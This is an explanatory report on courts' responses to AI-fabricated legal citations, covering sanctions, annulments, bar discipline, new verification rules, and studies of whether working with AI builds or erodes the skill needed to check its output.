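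In arbitration, a private decision-maker settles the dispute instead of a court, and the loser usually has fewer ways to challenge the result. A Quebec care home, Centre de Santé Osman, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when its beds were empty. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the home had missed a deadline in its contract. A Quebec court cannot overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, so the home and its trade association had to show a more basic fault.

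Looking up the authorities exposed the invented citations in the Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Judge Martin Sheehan found that the five authorities supporting Jeanniot's reasoning (an article, three court decisions and an arbitration ruling) did not exist. The references for the three court decisions led to other cases. The arbitration ruling was supposedly about a 30-day limit in a contract, and its number resembled that of a real decision applying a 30-day limit from Quebec's Labour Code. A reader who searched only for "30 days" could have taken the real decision as confirmation.

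Jeanniot's conclusion was not obviously wrong either. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar contractual deadline in a real 2012 case, so someone who knew the law would have found the award more plausible.

Anyone can check that the authorities did not exist, but Sheehan inferred that AI had produced them, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated part of his decision-making role, and annulled the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

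Sheehan stressed that the invented authorities were central to the award and that a less serious error might not justify annulment. India's Supreme Court was stricter, declaring that a decision must be set aside if even "an iota" of fake material entered it. The Indian rule gives a losing party a reason to look up every citation in a judgment, while checking the minor ones is less likely to help under the Quebec approach.

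### The errors nobody found

Some invented citations get past both the opponent and the court, so the real number is "almost certainly higher" than the documented one, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*. How much higher is unknown, but *Lacey* suggests which filings are most likely to be missing from Charlotin's database.

Suppose a reader has a two-in-nine chance of catching each bad citation, as Wilner did on his first reading. The chance of catching at least one in a filing with *n* bad citations is then 1 − (7/9)^*n*.

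| Bad citations in the filing | Chance that the reader catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 9 | 90% |

Catching one bad citation is often enough to expose the others, because the court can then order the lawyers to check the rest. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent filings with many errors relative to those with a single bad citation. The two-in-nine figure comes from one reader and one brief. It may be too high for ordinary filings, because nobody would have written about *Lacey* if Wilner had caught nothing.

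An appeal can still expose the errors, as it did for Payne and the Indian company, but many losing parties never appeal. Other parties settle, perhaps on worse terms because the other side's brief seemed to cite strong precedents, and then no judge rules on the citations.

A proper estimate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anybody had complained about them. Looking up the case names and numbers would take little effort, but finding the misrepresented cases would mean reading every cited decision.

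## What courts punish and what professional rules require

American judges punish fabricated citations mainly under rules that predate ChatGPT and do not mention AI. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, suspended two immigration lawyers over briefs that cited invented cases. The judges explained that a lawyer breaks the court's rules by signing and filing a false citation, whether it came from software or from the lawyer's "own natural intelligence." They said that using AI for research or drafting does not itself break those rules.

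### Routes to a sanction

Federal trial judges mostly rely on Rule 11 to sanction fabricated citations. Anyone who presents a filing certifies that, as far as they know after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances," its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented case is not existing law, so the dispute is usually about whether the inquiry was reasonable. In *Park v. Kim*, where a lawyer cited the nonexistent *Matter of Bourguignon*, the Second Circuit said that lawyers must at least read the decisions they rely on, which also confirms that the decisions exist.

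The procedure under Rule 11 depends on who raises the problem. An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the motion to the other side and give it 21 days to withdraw the filing without penalty. A judge can act without that delay but has to give the signer a chance to explain. A judge acting alone can impose a fine payable to the court but cannot use Rule 11 to make the signer pay the opponent's legal costs.

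In New York's federal courts, a judge who imposes sanctions on their own initiative must also find bad faith. Judge Katherine Polk Failla explained in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that bad faith covers knowingly false statements and conscious avoidance, which means recognizing a high probability that something is true and choosing not to find out. Castel had reached the same finding about Schwartz in *Mata*. But in March 2024 Judge Jesse Furman declined to sanction Michael Cohen or the lawyer who had filed Cohen's three invented cases, because he thought the lawyer had been negligent but had not acted in bad faith. A lawyer who did not know that chatbots invent cases therefore has some defense under this standard, though fewer judges will believe that claim each year.

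Federal courts can also use their inherent power to punish bad-faith conduct, even when no specific rule covers it. They can make one side pay the other's costs or, in extreme cases, end the lawsuit. A separate statute lets courts charge lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" for the extra costs.

Appeals courts have their own rules, which require a brief to support its arguments with citations to authorities. A nonexistent case is not an authority. The court can also suspend or disbar a lawyer from practice there for "conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar." The Ninth Circuit could therefore find that Mike Singh Sethi, who signed the *LNU* briefs, broke the rules by filing them, without deciding what he knew at the time.

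A federal court can exclude lawyers only from its own cases. The power to take away a law license belongs to a state's highest court or bar authorities.

| Route | What the court must find | Typical penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | The signer's inquiry was unreasonable | Fine or the opponent's costs |
| Rule 11, judge acting alone | Bad faith, in New York's federal courts | Fine paid to the court, struck filing |
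| Inherent power | Bad faith | Opponent's costs, loss of the case |
| Appellate rules | Missing authority or unbecoming conduct | Fine, suspension from that court |
| State bar discipline | Breach of a conduct rule | Reprimand, suspension, disbarment |

### Why the signer stays responsible

The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a lawyer who signs a filing under Rule 11 cannot leave the duty to check it to a partner or a trusted subordinate. A 1993 amendment normally makes the firm responsible too, but the signer remains responsible for the whole document, however many people worked on it.

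The *LNU* briefs were filed without that check. Law graduates at Sethi's firm who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments and chose the cases, and the firm told them to check their own citations. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing such drafts, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession." The judges also gave Sethi no credit for the firm's ban on AI or for not knowing that a subordinate had ignored it, because by signing the brief he vouched for it, whatever tools were used to write it.

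The same reasoning applies to invented facts. In the Ohio appeals ruling *2026 Ohio 965* (2026), a lawyer attributed inflammatory statements to a prosecutor who never made them. The lawyer admitted that a staff member's AI tools had produced the quotations, but the judges ordered the lawyer, not the staff member, to explain why they should not impose sanctions.

Judges are less consistent about local counsel, the locally admitted lawyers whom many federal courts require out-of-state lawyers to work with. In the Delaware case in which local counsel received the brief at the last minute, the judge found that all three lawyers had violated the conduct rules. The judge spared the local lawyer, who had accepted responsibility, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two, Law360 reports. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where both sides had cited invented cases, Judge Aycock removed all four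 lawyers but barred only the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. An Oregon judge was harsher, ordering local counsel to pay more than $14,000 for failing to "meaningfully participate" in a case despite a warning. Local counsel evidently have the same duty as the lawyers who write the brief, but judges often consider them less to blame.

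### Candor, repetition and harm

Sethi and Rounds lost the right to practice before the Ninth Circuit mainly because of their conduct after filing the brief. Rounds noticed two bad citations while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then asked the court to replace the nonexistent *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder* with two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, calling the originals "typographical errors." The names sound alike, but the volume and page numbers are different, and the real cases did not support most of the points in the brief. In court, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later, under further questioning, that it was possible.

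The judges inferred that both lawyers knew the typing-error story was false. They fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both for six months. They said a lighter penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first asked to correct the brief. The clients had won their appeal, so the outcome for them does not explain the severity of the penalty.

Under the *LNU* ruling, a lawyer who finds a hallucination in a filing must immediately tell the court and the opponent what kind of error it is and how it happened. Quietly substituting a real case is not enough. AI's role in the error does not affect whether the original filing broke the rules, but hiding that role can be a second and more serious violation.

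The Fifth Circuit (2026) also fined a lawyer $2,500, partly because she was "not forthcoming" when the judges asked about her reply brief. She had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had not verified it. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

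In *Flycatcher*, the trademark case, Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, did himself the most damage by continuing to cite fakes after Judge Failla had challenged him. His written explanation attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from a law firm's article about *Mata*. His next proposed brief cited a nonexistent federal case from Washington, D.C., on a question of New York law. Failla noted that citing a D.C. decision for that purpose should give any reasonable lawyer pause.

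Feldman said he could no longer afford Westlaw and had run his first brief through three rounds of AI review. But he also said he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library and had not had time to go. Failla answered that he should not have used a citation he could not verify.

Failla weighed five factors in deciding whether to end Affable's defense: bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, whether Feldman had corrected it, and whether he was likely to do it again. All five counted against him. On February 5, 2026, she entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits and only the damages remained to be set. In October, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer, evidently Feldman, to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the errors, noting that the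 lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Affable had not written any of the briefs. Rule 11 does not let a judge fine clients for their lawyers' unsound legal arguments, but a default judgment can cost a client far more than a fine. Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which clients are bound by what their chosen lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests Affable could presumably sue Feldman for malpractice.

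At the lighter end of the range, a Maine judge only required a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that two Pennsylvania lawyers were responsible for at least eight invented citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers.

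Penalties can be much higher when judges order payment of the opponent's legal fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes these four decisions, all from March 2026.

| Case | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Sixth Circuit) | $15,000 from each lawyer, over $30,000 in fees, double costs | Referral for possible discipline |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon) | $15,500, plus over $94,000 in fees | Court dismissed the clients' claims for good |
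| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* (Alabama) | Over $47,000 in fees | Three-month suspension from the district, removal from the case |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* (Alabama) | Over $55,000 in fees | Referral to the state bar |

The fees depend on how much work the other side did, so they are a poor measure of how seriously a judge took the errors. The penalties also reflect several factors. In *Couvrette*, for example, the lawyers had also filed a false word count and broken rules on exhibits, so the dismissal was not for the citations alone.

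### Losing the right to practice

One suspension can lead to another. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, suspended Sethi because the Ninth Circuit had. The Board's order also suspends him from practice before the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. His firm works mainly on immigration cases, so the second suspension probably hurts it more than the first. Both run for six months from June 13, 2026.

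Sethi argued that a duty to disclose AI use or verify citations would protect the public adequately. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Judge Mullane (2026) disagreed, finding that lesser measures would not be enough given the misconduct the Ninth Circuit had described. The Board presumes that its discipline should follow a federal court's, and Sethi had not overcome that presumption. The Board also found his claims of hardship to clients too vague.

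On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four invented cases in a security company's lawsuit against the city. When the federal judge ordered her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she first offered three other cases with different years, courts or names. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The judge imposed a $7,500 penalty and found that she had misrepresented seven real cases.

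But Wilson's suspension is weak evidence of how Ohio would discipline a lawyer for invented citations alone. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. In one, her clients won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her for mishandling a dispute over a roof. The $7,500 penalty was about 1% of the more than $647,000 she owed. She had agreed to pay the penalty at $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

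State discipline is slower than a judge's sanctions. The Ohio suspension came 13 months after the federal penalty. By April 2026, the California State Bar had charged two lawyers over AI errors, and a third had accepted a short suspension, according to California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026).

### What the conduct rules require

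Each state has its own rules of professional conduct, mostly based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The Model Rules are not binding until a state adopts them, and states often change the wording. Six of the Model Rules matter most for fabricated citations.

| Model Rule | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Competence | "the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation" |
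| 1.3 | Diligence | "reasonable diligence and promptness" |
| 3.1 | Legal arguments | A basis in law and fact "that is not frivolous" |
| 3.3 | Candor | Never "knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal," and correct important false statements already made |
| 5.1 | Supervising lawyers | Reasonable efforts to see that the firm's lawyers follow the rules |
| 5.3 | Supervising other help | Reasonable efforts to see that nonlawyers' work meets the lawyer's duties |

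In 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, the ABA amended an official comment on Rule 1.1 to advise lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology." Its ethics committee applied the rules to generative AI in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, which is advice rather than law. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become AI experts. Managers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them.

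Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer does not need to read every contract if the AI tool's summaries proved accurate when the lawyer compared them with a sample of the contracts. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority, an omission that a citation lookup cannot find.

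The candor rule requires lawyers to disclose decisions that bind the court and directly contradict their position, but only decisions they know about. A lawyer who lets a chatbot do the research and never learns of such a decision does not break that rule. The competence rule has to cover this case, because a competent lawyer would have looked for the decision.

### What competence means here

Competence under Rule 1.1 includes legal knowledge, but a lawyer does not need that knowledge at the start of a case. Another official comment allows lawyers to take on a completely unfamiliar field if they do the necessary study. Schwartz could therefore have accepted a federal bankruptcy question after thirty years in state court. His failure was relying on ChatGPT instead of doing that study.

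Competence also includes knowledge of the tool. According to Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026), a New York judge wrote in early 2026 that AI had arrived in the legal profession and that lawyers must educate themselves about it. The judge fined two lawyers $1,000 each and ordered their firm to pay $8,000. But in *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit considered it irrelevant to most of the violations whether anyone at Sethi's firm knew that AI makes mistakes. Someone who reads every cited case will find the invented ones without knowing anything about language models.

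Knowing an AI tool's faults can make a lawyer's position worse, because the candor rule covers only knowing falsehoods. The Ninth Circuit suggested, without deciding, that a lawyer who files unchecked quotations from a tool known to be unreliable might violate California's version of the rule.

Under these rules, judges have mostly punished lawyers for failing to check what they filed. In *Heimkes*, the Alabama judge recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice. According to UIC Law Library, the lawyer had filed fabricated citations and false statements of law without verifying or correcting them. It makes sense to call this incompetence under Rule 1.1, which requires thoroughness and preparation as well as knowledge.

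Legal knowledge still matters because checking that a case exists satisfies only part of a lawyer's duty. The Ninth Circuit described the "bare minimum" as confirming that the cases and quotations are real and that each case discusses the issue. Beyond that, a competent lawyer "must also read and reason."

Lawyers would therefore still have a duty to read the cases they cite even if AI improved greatly. If a model invented only one citation in 5,000, a lawyer might plausibly argue that a reasonable inquiry no longer includes looking up every citation. But the lawyer would still have to learn whether the cases support the client's position and how the opponent might use them.

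### England and people without lawyers

England's leading judgment is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister at the start of her career cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against the London borough of Haringey. In the other, an £89 million claim involving Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI.

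The judges said a court's response could include public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt, but chose to refer her to her regulator, partly because she was junior and there were questions about her training. They wrote that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps. American supervision rules place a similar duty on a firm's managers.

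A later English case suggests that a lawyer can lose the right to practice without being dishonest. Abishek Kumar, who was on England's register of foreign lawyers, faced a disciplinary tribunal after a conviction for knowingly employing someone who was not allowed to work in Britain. He answered the charges with false AI-generated citations. When the regulator pointed them out, he sent more citations of little use, and an AI-drafted email explaining the first mistakes contained further errors. Nobody alleged that he had been dishonest, and he said he had not known about the problem of false citations. But Dino (2026) reports in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* that the tribunal concluded either the conviction or the citations alone would have justified striking him off.

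Self-represented people have no law license to lose, but Rule 11 still applies to them. An inquiry that is reasonable for someone without legal training may be less thorough than a lawyer's. Outcomes vary widely. The Missouri court that received at least 22 invented citations dismissed the appeal and ordered the man who filed them to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's legal fees, even though he blamed the consultant he had hired. The British tribunal that believed Catherine Harber's account imposed no penalty for the nine fake decisions, although she lost her tax appeal on other grounds.

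In the New York case *LeTennier*, the judges fined the lawyer $5,000 for the hallucinations, according to NYSBA. They also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal, in which the client had filed several motions himself.

Courts have good reason to treat people without lawyers more gently the first time, because they may not know that a chatbot can make up a case, and a warning fixes that. But the opponent's costs are the same whoever filed the fake case, and a second offense after a warning is much harder to excuse.

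### New rules on verification

Some courts and regulators now want an explicit promise that someone has checked the citations.

| State | What the signer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | The state's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 |
| California | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, as part of the candor rule | State Bar proposal; comments closed August 6, 2026, and it was not in force in October |
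| Texas | State that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | The state's Supreme Court gave preliminary approval on June 26, 2026 |

The Florida entry comes from UNC Law Library and the other two from Demir. The proposed Texas wording is the clearest about misrepresented cases because it includes holdings. Someone could read "accurately cited" in the Florida wording as covering only the name, volume and page. Demir also notes that California requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinated output. This is a sensible precaution, since judges have issued orders with invented citations.

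Earlier rules focused on whether the filer had used AI. In May 2023, days after the errors in *Mata* became widely known, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule for its own cases that November but dropped it in 2024.

Critics of such rules argue that anyone who signs a brief already vouches for its citations, so a second promise adds paperwork without adding a duty. Lawyers can also break a rule by accident if every court writes its own. Rules about AI use are especially awkward now that Westlaw, Lexis and ordinary writing programs contain AI, because a lawyer may not know whether a draft has passed through it. An advisory note to the Ninth Circuit's rules reflects the critics' position. The court does not regulate how anyone produces a filing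 and relies on the signature instead.

The best argument for a new rule is that people can learn something from it that they do not know. A self-represented litigant will probably never read a comment on Rule 1.1, but might notice a line above the signature for confirming that every case exists. It is also easier to prove that a promise was false when the promise is specific. Under Florida's approach, filers must verify the authorities whatever their source, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI. But people sign standard forms without reading them, and LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the *Mata* brief was true. Nobody seems to have tested whether filers who make such a promise cite fewer fake cases.

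The Ninth Circuit does make an exception for people it has already caught, where the risk is known to be high. For two years, every lawyer at Sethi's firm must state under penalty of perjury whether anyone used generative AI for a filing, name the tool, and certify that the signer personally reviewed the filing and that its citations are real.

### Whether penalties deter

Penalties and the number of cases have both grown since the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, about 2.4 times the 2025 pace. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama concluded in *Johnson v. Dunn* that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, because there were so many earlier cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them. Eight months later, another lawyer in the same district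 received the three-month suspension in *Rivera*.

These counts do not show that penalties fail. If three times as many people filed AI-written briefs and penalties halved the share containing a fake citation, the number of bad briefs would still rise by half. Better detection could also raise the counts. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes growing criticism of lawyers who miss their opponents' fakes. If that criticism makes lawyers check more carefully, the number of known cases will rise even if the number of fakes does not.

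The earlier cost comparison suggests which lawyers a penalty can influence. A check is worthwhile only if the expected loss *L* exceeds *c*/*p*. If someone discovers half of the fakes, as before, the total loss from being caught, including lost clients, must exceed 2*c*/*p*.

| Filer | Cost of a check (*c*) | Believed chance of a fake (*p*) | Loss needed if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk | $10 | 1% | over $2,000 |
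| Knows the risk, but the brief is due in minutes | $200 | 1% | over $40,000 |
| Believes the tool cannot invent cases | $10 | 0.01% | over $200,000 |

On these invented figures, even the *Mata* penalty is enough to make the first filer check. The third would ignore almost any penalty a court has imposed, and would respond much better to learning that the tool invents cases. Severe penalties might help indirectly by making the news. Better detection can also substitute for larger fines. Half the penalty would be enough to make each filer check if opponents found every fake instead of half of them.

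Judges who favor harsher penalties point out that fines of a few thousand dollars have not stopped people like Feldman, who kept filing false citations while facing sanctions. Small fines also leave others with most of the cost. Dealing with nine bad citations in *Lacey* cost the judge and the opponent far more than $5,000. A suspension also protects future clients, whether or not it deters anyone else.

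Rule 11, however, limits a sanction to what suffices to deter. Heavy penalties also often fall on clients. Affable lost its defense, and the clients in *Couvrette* lost their claims. A malpractice suit may not make up for these losses, since the roof owners in Ohio were still waiting for Wilson to pay their $625,000. Lawyers who discover an honest mistake will also be tempted to hide it if it can end their careers.

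Judges can reduce that temptation by reserving the worst penalties for lawyers who lie or repeat the error, as the Ninth Circuit and Failla did. This works only if lawyers believe that a prompt admission will bring a lighter penalty. The Delaware and *LNU* decisions give them some reason to believe it. But a lawyer who privately corrects a brief before anyone complains may never appear in a published ruling, so the known cases cannot show how often candor leads to a lighter penalty.

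## Whether working with AI builds or erodes the knowledge needed to check it

The conduct rules let a lawyer take on an unfamiliar field after doing the necessary study, but AI tools can now do much of that study. Some lawyers and teachers worry that this will leave too few people able to check the tools' work. Their argument goes like this:

1. Checking AI-written work takes expertise.
2. Beginners gain expertise by doing the work themselves.
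3. AI now does much of the work on which beginners used to learn.
4. So fewer beginners will learn enough to check it.

The argument hardly applies to invented cases, because a beginner can check whether a case exists. It matters for harder checks, such as noticing that a draft stretches a real holding or omits a controlling decision. The radiology results somewhat support the claim that checking takes expertise. AI has also clearly taken over some beginners' work. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, mentions drafting contract provisions, writing legal memos and summarizing case law.

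The least certain claim is that beginners learn less when AI does part of the work. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas takes the traditional view that young lawyers become good by reading difficult judgments, not summaries. That may be true over a whole career, but experiments lasting a few hours have given mixed results.

### Law students who started with AI

In fall 2025, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota ran a randomized trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). All the students worked on the same unfamiliar problem, about restrictions on goods that bind later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the trial's four tasks.

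| Task | Time limit | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the rule, using five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts, with the first memo at hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

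Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the researchers told students in the AI group to upload the legal sources and ask Gemini for the rule. The students then had to read the sources themselves, check Gemini's answer against them and ask follow-up questions.

Using AI improved students' first memo by 50% to 70%, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The average student without AI was at the 25th percentile for quality, and the average student with AI was at the 71st. On multiple-choice questions, the two groups scored almost the same, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. The group that had used AI then wrote better memos on a new set of facts, even though neither group could use AI this time.

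Bednar and colleagues had predicted the opposite and registered that prediction before the trial, so they are unlikely to have designed it to favor AI. Schwarcz thinks AI helped students understand the law and that this understanding carried over to the second memo. As evidence, he points out that the AI group's advantage on that memo disappears after controlling for the quality of the first.

Better notes would explain this equally well. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group had a better summary of the law to work from, which AI had helped write. The multiple-choice scores fit this explanation better than Schwarcz's, since students who understood the law better should have answered more questions correctly without notes, though six questions are too few to rule out a small difference. On either explanation, the trial found no sign that starting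 with AI left students knowing less.

One reader objected in Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources without AI. Someone replying on behalf of the researchers said that the sources were only 12 pages long, that the memo was meant to be about 750 words, and that the comparison group used 69.46 minutes on average. The respondent took that average as a sign that the students had enough time, but it could also mean that many of them worked right up to the limit. A group with a whole day to read might have matched the AI group, though junior lawyers do not always get that long.

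### Strong drafts that got worse

The results of the revision task were less encouraging. The lowest-scoring memos gained nearly two points after students revised them with Gemini, while some of the best lost as many as eight. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that made precise sentences vaguer.

Some of the pattern may be due to luck in grading rather than AI. A memo with an unusually high score will tend to score lower the next time, and one with an unusually low score will tend to score higher. A comparison with students who revised without AI would show how much of the change was luck, but every student in the trial used AI for this task.

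If the losses are real, they are a problem for the usual advice to write a draft first and use AI only to polish it. AI polishing in the last 20 minutes before filing could remove the precision from a holding the lawyer had worded carefully, when there is least time to check the new wording against the opinion.

### Programmers who learned less

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a clear loss among programmers. They gave 52 people two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

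The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If AI made no difference to learning, a gap at least that large would occur in about 1 in 100 such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find errors in code and are the closest thing in the quiz to checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI became better at debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

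They also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
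| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. The group without AI must have averaged roughly two-thirds, so people who used the assistant to understand the code learned about as much as people who had no assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may be more inclined to ask for explanations.

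People who had the assistant find their errors did worst, even though they spent the longest on the tasks. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check its own citations, as Schwartz did, may likewise spend time without learning to check them.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Experts might also lose their skills if AI does the work for long enough. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Their clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without the AI. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those done before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of those done after.

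That is a drop of about a fifth among doctors who were already trained. But the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had a similar AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

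| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but the three who had found growths least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The apparent gain almost vanished when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than before. The study was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. Those doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

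Training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past records of six endoscopists. Those who trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who trained without it. With so few doctors, the difference may reflect individual differences between them more than the training.

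These studies neither establish a lasting loss of skill nor rule one out. They are also only indirect evidence about lawyers, because spotting a growth on a screen is quite unlike reading a judicial opinion.

### Summaries in place of opinions

In the Minnesota trial, the AI group had the sources as well as Gemini's summary. Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, tested students who had only a summary. They randomly assigned criminal justice undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI-generated summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. The study was double-blind, so neither the students nor the people running it were supposed to know who had which version. Students with the summary could not answer the questions correctly or fully.

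Shostak and colleagues attribute this to nuances that the summary left out. A professor's summary would also leave things out, and the study did not include one for comparison, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular or about how well the students could reason. It does show why a lawyer cannot check a summary without reading the opinion, which contains the missing details.

An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), found a similar contrast. In it, 206 law students reviewed legal complaints with AI-generated summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting reduced review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the original wording in view, so a reader can check a passage by glancing at the sentences around it.

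### Stronger and weaker beginners

Averages can hide large differences between beginners. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) discusses *The Widening Gap*, a 2024 study of novice programmers by Prather and colleagues. Stronger novices could ignore the AI's poor suggestions and used it to work faster. The suggestions could lead struggling students further off course, and some overestimated how much they understood. Even among beginners, then, those who know more seem better at rejecting bad advice.

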